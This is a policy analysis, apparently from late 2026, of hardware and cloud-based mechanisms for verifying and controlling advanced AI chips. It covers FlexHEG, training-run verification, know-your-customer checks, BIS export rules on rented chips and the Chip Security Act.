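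One hardened enclosure is easier to defend than thousands of exposed blocks, but a flaw in the guarantee processor could compromise the whole system. The processor also sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. Chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so the slowdown could decide whether anyone would buy chips with the processor. FlexHEG's designers said they were confident that some version was feasible, but that early versions might be less secure and could enforce only simpler rules. They thought strong physical protection might take several years.

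Some monitoring could happen outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes network taps that would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the work the developer had declared. Data centres could add some of these taps to their existing chips. But researchers still need a way to show from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

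### Checking a training run

Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs would leave more of the work to inspectors. The chip's firmware would take snapshots of the weights in its memory at random times, because a developer who knew the timing could swap in fake weights beforehand.

The developer would store each snapshot of the weights, while the chip would save only a hash, a short number calculated from the snapshot. Finding different weights that gave the same hash would be practically impossible. An inspector could later read the hash from the chip and ask the developer for the matching weights and the transcript of the run.

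The inspector would then check whether the transcript was genuine by recomputing samples of the training run. They would train one saved version of the model on the recorded data for a short stretch and check that the result was close to the next saved version. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small hardware differences would probably prevent an exact match anyway. Developers would not want to hand over their models or data, so Shavit proposed running the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted.

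Inspectors would need to check few chips if the training run was large. Suppose the rules ban runs above about 10²⁵ operations, and a company with 100,000 H100s secretly does a run twice that size. The excess alone would keep 314 chips busy for a year. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips would save at least one in any 30-day period. By Shavit's formula, 771 inspections a year would then give a 90% chance of catching the company. If the limit and the run were both about 13 times as large, 60 inspections a year would be enough, because many more of the company's chips would hold evidence.

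Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take worldwide. To catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. More inspectors would be needed as the number of chips in the world grew.

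These figures depend on inspectors being able to recognise a forged transcript, and nobody has shown that they can. Three years after Shavit pointed this out, Ansari found no provably secure method, and no working system that could handle the largest training runs. Baker and colleagues also list forged code and data as an open research problem.

The firmware also cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, which is just as serious a problem. As a temporary measure, Shavit proposed exempting some chips from monitoring and persuading developers to exempt fewer over time. While any chips were exempt, inspectors could confirm only that the monitored chips had not broken the rules, and a dishonest developer could break them using the exempt chips.

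### How secure the hardware has to be

Chip owners would have years of unsupervised access to the hardware meant to restrict them. Ansari argues that this hardware only needs to be tamper-evident (showing signs of an attack afterwards) rather than tamper-proof (withstanding any attack), because tamper evidence is enough for nuclear inspectors.

The case for chips that measure or limit their own use depends on who is likely to attack them. A company trying to avoid fees or paperwork would probably tamper with the firmware, which existing security features can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group might disrupt the chip's voltage to make it skip a check, so the defences should make cheating cost more than complying. Government laboratories could cut open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors should be able to see the damage.

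A hostile government could do more harm by altering the design before production, which would put the same hidden flaw in every chip. Petrie proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a reliable way to compare such images with the approved design.

Tamper evidence helps only if an inspector eventually sees the chip. Training-run verification can meet that condition, because developers would have to accept visits and a refusal would look suspicious. But tamper evidence does very little about chips smuggled to China, where American inspectors can't follow. A licence check meant to stop smuggled chips has to survive the attack, or at least make it too expensive to repeat. Ansari's lower standard is therefore not enough for export control, the use that mattered most in Washington.

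Petrie's main goal was to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Unlocking 10,000 would cost $100,000 per chip, two to three times the value of a smuggled chip, based on the 2024 estimate of $5 billion to $7 billion for 140,000 chips. If the same budget unlocked 100,000 chips, the cost would fall to $10,000 each, and smuggling would be profitable again. The design would therefore have to make attackers repeat most of the work for every chip.

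### What existed by 2026, and who paid for it

According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured Petrie's security blocks or a FlexHEG device by April 2026, or tested either against a physical attack. Many of the parts existed, as CNAS (2024) had noted. For example, the H100 can hide a customer's work from the machine's owner. But Ansari reports that this protection could not yet cover a job shared between several chips, and the largest training runs use thousands.

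Other researchers were more optimistic about verification in general. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that countries could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, in some cases using existing hardware. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. They expected the layers that relied on chips and monitoring devices to remain open to cheating until research advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were closer to ready because they needed no new technology.

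Britain paid for some of the early work on FlexHEG. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, commissioned the series of reports that includes *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). The earlier *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) had four authors, two of whom worked at ARIA. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered further money on the grounds that AI agreements between rival countries would need verification. The amounts and the share that went to prototypes are unconfirmed.

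In July 2025, Baker and colleagues were still calling for research funding, pilot programmes and tests by paid attackers. They suggested that philanthropists, government AI security institutes or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could provide the money.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a commercial reason for chipmakers such as Nvidia to pay for hardware that made their chips easier to govern. The proposal would have lowered the number of chips that companies could export to less trusted countries under a licence exception. They could then have exported more, up to about the original limit of 1,700, if BIS had certified the additional chips as highly secure. But the proposal relied on the country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. In this case, the change of policy in Washington removed a possible source of funding for the hardware.

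### When it could have been ready

Ansari uses estimates of 18 months to four years to develop hardened chips and four more years to deploy them. A programme begun in January 2024 would therefore have made them widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. Ansari also estimates when the few governments with leading chipmakers on their territory will have lost some of their power to require new features, which is about 2032 on the pessimistic estimate and about 2036 on the optimistic one. These dates are rough, but a programme begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035, too late on the pessimistic estimate.

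Political support would have decided whether anyone started developing these mechanisms. BIS showed some interest in October 2023, when it asked for comments on limiting how fast a chip could exchange data outside an approved group. Ansari rates that limit as "speculative" when built into the chip, which is lower than the ratings for the security blocks and FlexHEG. Newer training methods also need far less communication between chips. No development programme followed under Biden, and the political shift in 2025 can't explain that.

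The design flaws also don't explain why the US government did so little to find out whether the chips could work. Ansari recommends that governments fund the research first and regulate later. If the government had wanted working chips, the unfinished design would have been a reason to fund that research.

More research money would not settle who controls remote shutdown. Ansari rates it as politically "speculative" because a government that issued the licences could shut down data centres in other countries. FlexHEG's designers have suggested requiring a majority of participating governments to approve some decisions, but nobody has worked out the details.

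Some people in countries that import chips might accept such an arrangement. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) for FlexHEG and similar controls under an international body. He thinks they would make it safer for poorer countries to keep using freely downloadable AI models. But an American government that wanted the switch to enforce its own export controls would have had little reason to share it.

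Offline licensing through firmware is a better test of political demand, because it might have taken only a year and needed no new chips. Biden had nine months left in office when the design appeared, but no draft rule followed under him or, in 2025, under Trump. The lack of interest therefore began before Washington turned to competitiveness, though officials may have had good reasons for it. The firmware version would have been easier to break than Petrie's blocks and would still have created the remote shutdown power that Nvidia's security chief warned about.

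## Whether cloud firms could check their customers

Cloud providers don't need new circuits or sealed enclosures to check their customers, because they keep the chips themselves. If these checks also stalled, engineering problems are unlikely to be the reason.

### How a check would work

To run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider has to identify the people who own or control the customer named on the contract. It then adds up the computing power that accounts with the same owner have used, and reports the customer or refuses the job if the total passes a threshold.

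Billing records give only an upper limit on that total. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would therefore take at least 2.8 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips running for about two months. Training runs never reach top speed. If the chips averaged 40% of it, the same run would take 7 million chip-hours.

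The provider doesn't know that percentage, so it would have to assume the worst and flag everyone who used 2.8 million chip-hours. Some of those customers would have done only 40% of the work the threshold was meant to catch. That seems tolerable if the provider only asks flagged customers questions, but less so if it refuses to serve them.

### What a provider would miss

A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting a training run between several cloud firms, as in RAND's BLOOM example. The firms could catch this by pooling their records, but they are competitors, and the records would reveal their biggest customers. A government agency could add up each customer's usage instead, but it would need reports on customers well below the threshold, and every firm would have to trace its customer to the same owner.

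A cloud firm's checks may also miss users who rent access through third parties. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, reached Nvidia's A100 chips this way. A cloud firm renting to such a third party could check it thoroughly and find a legitimate business. The firm would learn about iFlyTek only if the third party also checked its own customers and reported what it found.

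Providers also see little of what their customers run. They can measure power use, memory traffic and the data passing between chips, but they don't normally read a customer's code or data. Researchers have claimed 95% accuracy in telling AI training from other work, but only in settings where nobody was trying to disguise a job.

Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 large jobs are training runs a regulator cares about, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would flag 95 of the 100 and 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so only about one flag in six would be right. The provider could ask all 590 customers what they were doing, and the honest ones would explain. A customer with something to hide could mix other work into the run or pad its traffic, and the 95% figure doesn't cover that case. Even a perfect classifier would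 not reveal what the model was for.

A rule could avoid the need to classify workloads by limiting how much computing power certain customers may rent, whatever they run on it. The US government eventually took this approach after trying a much broader one.

### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposed customer checks, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers rent American servers and move on before investigators can trace them. In January 2021, Trump ordered the department to address this, and Biden's Executive Order 14110 later added duties concerning AI.

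The proposal therefore covered every American seller of "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. This included free trials, content delivery networks, proxy services and the servers that look up internet addresses. American resellers had the same duties as the firms they bought from. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud firms had none, because commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order.

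Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, mainly to find out which customers were foreign. It would then verify the identities of foreign customers and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or had "substantial control" over it. If five partners each owned 20% of a company, none would meet the 25% threshold, and the provider would have to decide which of them had substantial control. The department was asking for comments on what that term should mean.

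Firms could choose how to verify customers. They would keep the records for two years after a customer closed an account or last used it, and certify once a year that the programme was up to date. The certificate would include how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

Foreign resellers would have needed programmes that met the same standards. An American provider that found evidence that a reseller was not running one would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This would have partly closed the route iFlyTek used, though a company that quietly lent its account to someone else would have been harder to catch than an intermediary that admitted to being a reseller.

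Under the AI duty, providers would have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and who the customer was. The department left the technical threshold for a later rule, saying only that the threshold might include computing power. Providers would not have had to monitor every job, but "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that such training was taking place, so a firm that deliberately avoided finding out could still face penalties.

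The proposal set no limit on how many chips a Chinese company could rent. The commerce secretary could have restricted accounts from a particular country or person, but only after an investigation had linked them to malicious cyber activity.

### What it would have cost

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure was its count of the main American cloud providers. It reached the higher figure by adding all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it said most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

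It then estimated the cost of managers' and lawyers' time. Writing a programme would take a manager about two weeks. Each update would take between half a week and two weeks, plus two or three days of a lawyer's time. About half of providers would have foreign resellers, and explaining the rule to them would take around three weeks. This work would be a negligible burden for Amazon or Microsoft, but it might be a significant one for a small reseller, and 99% of the telecommunications resellers had 500 employees or fewer.

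The cost of checking new accounts was harder to estimate because it grows with the number of customers. The department also admitted that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because cloud firms don't disclose it. The estimated number of firms had a 73-fold range, which was too wide to settle whether the rule was worth its cost.

### What the industry objected to

The department had already asked for views in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Most thought the checks would be a burden, and many expected substantial costs. Some doubted the checks would work, saying skilled hackers would get past any identity check. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud firms because of the power to restrict accounts, or raised concerns about European and Californian privacy law.

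But few commenters seem to have opposed identity checks outright. The department reported that commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. It also made concessions by dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers, letting firms adjust their checks to the risk, and offering exemptions to providers with good security practices. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions.

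These comments predate Executive Order 14110, so they are evidence only about identity checks. A duty to report customers' training runs is more intrusive, and a cloud firm could easily have opposed it while accepting identity checks.

### Why the proposal is a useful test

The second round of comments closed on 29 April 2024. In December, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) told clients that the department might still update the rule before the end of the year. No final version is known to have followed.

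Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the AI reports and for the duties on foreign resellers. It left in place his own order of January 2021, which supported the identity checks. His officials could have finished that half of the rule without adopting any of Biden's policies, but they don't appear to have tried.

A shortage of political demand explains the stalled rule better than unready technology does. The department believed that many providers already collected the information it wanted, and commenters confirmed that providers normally collected email addresses and payment details. The objections were about cost and lost business, which agencies routinely address when they write rules. The shortage of demand began under Biden, whose administration did not finish the rule in the almost nine months it had after comments closed.

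Still, the proposal had a nontechnical design flaw. To find the handful of foreign customers who train very large models, it would have imposed paperwork on companies that sell web hosting and proxies. Egan and Heim's scheme would have exempted nearly all of those companies by requiring checks only above a high threshold, but Commerce never proposed it. The stall is therefore good evidence about a broad cybersecurity rule with AI added, but weaker evidence about checks designed for AI.

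### Checks as a condition of sale to China

Customer checks first took effect as a condition of selling chips to China. Since 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has let exporters apply for case-by-case review to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 there. Before that, BIS would presumably have refused such applications.

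An applicant must send BIS a description of the buyer's KYC procedures. It must also list every intended cloud user located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that military users and other barred parties will not have remote access to them. The buyer may not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name unless BIS agrees.

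The January terms already required checks similar to those BIS adopted in November, but for a different purpose. They allow ordinary Chinese companies to use the chips and are meant to keep the Chinese military out. They also depend on a buyer in China to check its own customers honestly. BIS said it would routinely confirm what applicants told it, but it can't easily inspect a Chinese data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that the policy would be hard to enforce.

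BIS seems to have expected to check applications only lightly, judging by its paperwork estimate. It predicted that each year there would be about 100 more licence applications and a total of 28.3 extra hours of work on the forms. That is 17 minutes per application, which leaves little time to find out who a Chinese cloud firm's customers are.

### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip sales by renting the same chips in third countries (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule took effect immediately.

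Anyone who exports advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are bound for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Lawyers differ on the number of embargoed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives 22, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 besides Macau.

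An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to pass the 12 million TPP threshold, close to TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) also gives 758, and adds that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would be enough. The AI Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice the threshold, 26.9 million TPP, per customer each year without a licence.

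A customer just below the line, with 757 H100s, could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 154 days at top speed, or in a little over a year at 40% of top speed. A run ten times that size would take more than ten years at the slower rate. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies train mid-sized models on rented chips, but it should prevent them from training the largest ones at any single site.

Because the threshold is a rate rather than a total, a provider only needs to know how many chips it has made available to the companies concerned, and doesn't have to keep a running count of chip-hours. It is less clear which companies' chips the provider should add together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes adding up the access that all such companies receive at a data centre, whereas Katten advises clients to track access for each customer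 group. If twenty unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 40 H100s, the data centre would be over the threshold by WilmerHale's method and far below it by Katten's.

BIS also counts "linked data centers" as one. These are separate sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data, even if their only links are digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading one large customer's computing across its own buildings.

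The provision seems less effective against a customer that splits its use among rival firms. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 without any operator exceeding the threshold. If it connected them for one training run, BIS could argue that the sites had become linked, but no operator would know how many chips the others had supplied. Training across separate sites is still slower than training at one, which limits the damage for now.

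### Who has to know what

The first duty falls on chip sellers, who must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS. This information must include whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. The 2024 proposal had a 25% ownership threshold, but the wording National Law Review quotes has none. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

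If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt before shipping. This could be the most effective part of the rule. BIS has no authority to question a Malaysian cloud firm's customers, but the firm needs chips, and its suppliers now can't safely sell to it unless it cooperates.

The rule also deals with intermediaries more directly than the 2024 proposal did. Holland & Knight noted that it covers a customer outside the listed countries who trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. In principle, this would catch a shell company fronting for a Chinese developer. It could also catch a European start-up that rents chips in Norway and sells the resulting model to a client in Shanghai. The chip seller would then depend on what the data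 centre knew about the start-up's clients, and the information would become less reliable with each further step.

The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips and requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing them. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

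Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Public comments close on 19 January 2027, so operators will have to apply or drop customers within a month of that date, and BIS may not have answered any comments by then.

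BIS made one exception, for computing power used only in commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, and the exporter has to report the arrangement. Katten warned that the exception may be less useful than it looks, because the rule's introduction seems to give operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they too need a licence.

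A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms' summaries don't include. For the five countries, exporters don't need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then file monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), each report lists the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. This is a small step towards a chip registry, although serial numbers aren't among the items listed.

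### Whether BIS may regulate a rented chip

American export law was written for things that cross borders, but a customer in Beijing can rent a chip that stays in Johor. BIS had advised companies that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* dates that position back nearly twenty years.

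The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology much as it controls the technology's export. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, this would require a finding that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reported. Two Republicans and two Democrats backed a Senate version, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

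WilmerHale pointed out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because the agency thought it needed the extra authority. Ten months after the House vote, BIS went ahead without that authority, attaching the duty to the chip rather than to the rental service. A licence requirement that depends on how the buyer will use the goods is a normal export control, so BIS seems to have solid legal authority over new shipments.

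BIS's position looks weaker for chips that are already abroad. A Malaysian operator who takes on a Chinese customer hasn't moved the chips or handed them to anyone, but BIS calls this a transfer. The 90-day deadline goes further, since it applies to operators who have changed nothing. WilmerHale noted that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these operators' licences would lift.

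BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, meaning it used more than half of the data centre's computing power. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese firm, the rented chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading the data centre's suppliers may have been breaking the law for three years. BIS encourages companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster called such claims contestable, which seems right given what BIS had been telling cloud firms.

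### The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rules compared

| | January 2024 proposal | January 2026 terms for H200 sales | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency economic powers and two executive orders | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The same act, with BIS's authority over remote access in doubt |
| Who carries the duty | American cloud firms and resellers, who must also hold foreign resellers to the standard | The exporter, using information from the buyer in China | The chip seller, then whoever holds the chips abroad |
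| Purpose | Trace foreign hackers and learn of large foreign training runs | Keep military and other barred users off chips sold to China | Stop companies from renting chips abroad that they may not buy |
| Threshold | None for identity checks; left for later for training reports | None; applies to each licence application | More than 12 million TPP |
| Main gaps | Foreign cloud firms, including American firms' subsidiaries | Relies on the buyer's own checks | Data centres in the United States; use split between unlinked sites |
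| Status on 4 December 2026 | No final version known | In force | In force, with comments open |

The November rule puts a heavier burden on the companies it affects, but it affects far fewer of them. Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud firm would have had to know its own customers. A chip seller now has to know its customers' customers and sometimes the people they serve. The November rule is better designed for AI because it covers fewer companies and includes a number that compliance officers can use, though it needed no technology that was unavailable in 2024.

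The 2024 proposal and the November rule also cover different places. The proposal would have applied to American cloud firms at home but not to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule applies to data centres abroad, whoever owns them, but National Law Review noted that it does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. A Chinese company that loses its 2,000 H100s in Johor could try to rent the same number in Virginia, and the rule would not require the provider to find out who owned the company. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap, since the Institute for Security and Technology describes it as covering some foreign use of computing power hosted in the United States.

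## What came back in 2026, and in what form

The November rule on rented chips came from the Commerce Department, but most of the revival took place in Congress and concerned one bill, the Chip Security Act. The bill did not get out of committee in 2025, but by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. By then it required much less new technology than the version Tom Cotton had introduced nineteen months earlier.

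### The months before the scandal

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 chips and Alibaba's was 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. The total was more than six times the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments, but the approvals show that Commerce was willing to let a lot of computing power into China legally.

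The House Foreign Affairs Committee moved the other way, voting 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January despite opposition from the White House, as Roll Call (2026) reported. In March, federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, the server maker in the $2.5 billion smuggling case. A week later, on 26 March, the committee took up the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the effort new urgency.

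Accounts of that vote differ. Bloomberg Government reported the same afternoon that the committee had approved the bill by an uncounted voice vote. But the bill's official history, reproduced on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, lists a recorded vote of 42–0 on that date. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga, gives the same count. The official record should settle the matter. A committee can take a voice vote and hold a recorded one later in the day, which may explain the discrepancy.

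The bill's supporters presented it as the president's own policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill supported the AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's "technical assistance" and from industry feedback. Some officials had therefore helped with the wording, but agencies often do this for bills they have not endorsed, and in mid-July the administration still had not taken a public position on this one.

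By then the bill had a route through the Senate. On 15 July, the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill was set to include it, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item that the senator's staff reposted. The senators in charge of a bill put together a manager's amendment as a package of changes, so a measure in it usually has support from senior members. The package also contained the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

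The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version 219–206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Huizenga had offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment to that version, but it is unconfirmed whether the House adopted it. The full Senate had apparently still not passed a defence bill by mid-October, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's text with a Senate committee's.

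The tracking bill was therefore in the Senate's planned package more than three months before the Nvidia scandal broke, and the scandal cannot explain its inclusion. The scandal may explain why the bill survived the final negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier.

### Megaspeed and the eleven days in November

On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues set out what followed. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had done so, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

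*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang later told senators Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also told House members that he did not believe Alice Huang was a Chinese agent.

The affair drew attention to the Commerce Department's earlier handling of Megaspeed. The Times reported that the department's agents had investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply them.

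By that day, Huang also had his job back. The White House had helped to rescue Nvidia's chief executive while one of its own departments was blacklisting his former customer, so it is hard to say that the administration as a whole had changed its mind. The main backers of the rule on rented chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had filed a week earlier, also seem to have been outside Commerce. Eastland reported that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the rule.

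Tracking might not have caught anything at Megaspeed. Nvidia maintained that it had counted all of the company's chips. If that count was right, the chips would have passed a location check, and any problem was with who was using them. The case would then support customer checks, which BIS adopted, more than the tracking bill that lawmakers began to push harder. If Megaspeed did smuggle chips, as investigators suspected, the argument for tracking is much stronger.

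Lawmakers had other reasons to act. Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress at the start of the month, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, publicly backed putting chip restrictions in the final defence bill.

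### The agreement of 3 December

In the first week of December, Huang spent more than 11 hours in a closed session with House members and then testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. He admitted there that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as reported in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast's explanation, after he questioned Nvidia's general counsel, was harsher. He thought the company probably had the controls of a video-game chipmaker.

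Shortly before the public hearing began, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, approved adding the three chip bills to the final defence package. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little. But the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas a draft lawmakers circulated in November would have banned sales of the most advanced chips permanently.

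The negotiators expected to release the package that week or soon afterwards. No final text appears to have been public on 4 December, so neither chamber had voted on it. Trump could still ask for changes, and the White House usually does its last lobbying at this stage.

A veto seems unlikely. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of Brookings argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign this one because he wanted the military spending. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He gave that estimate before Scott's approval became public, so it is probably too low now.

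### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga offered the most recent full text, dated 28 June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives. If the final version is close to it, Commerce would have to start assessing possible "chip security mechanisms" on the day the bill became law. It would have to report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027.

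That leaves about three months between the proposed rule and the final one. Commerce took three years to meet a 180-day deadline for its cloud proposal, so the bill's date is not a very reliable guide to when the requirement would start.

Once the rule applied, exporters could ship an advanced AI chip abroad only if it was secured by a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had diverted it to a forbidden destination. The bill gives three main examples of such a mechanism:

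- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular attestations by an American company, or another one that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- a location check based on timed replies

To use the attestation route, an American company would have to show that it kept continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do this for its own data centre in Malaysia. A small Malaysian cloud firm would more likely need inspectors or the location check.

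Dorsey wrote that the bill lets companies choose the method that suits them best. The June text leaves more of that choice to Commerce, which could require different methods for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could accept attestations in Germany but require location checks in Southeast Asia.

Commerce could also choose to ask for little. The requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with the department's own recommendations, which must be technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technology leadership. A department that opposed tracking could recommend a yearly count and still comply.

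The text deals sensibly with chips that fail to respond. The final rule could require companies to tell BIS if a mechanism did not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, after a reasonable time for repairs. This would give an honest operator time to fix a broken server without letting a smuggler leave a chip's location unconfirmed indefinitely.

Besides its exclusions for kill switches and hardware changes, the bill exempts companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Commerce could waive the requirements as an "undue burden," but only if the secretary also found that they were inconsistent with national security and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress would then get 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical justification.

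### From location tracking to counting

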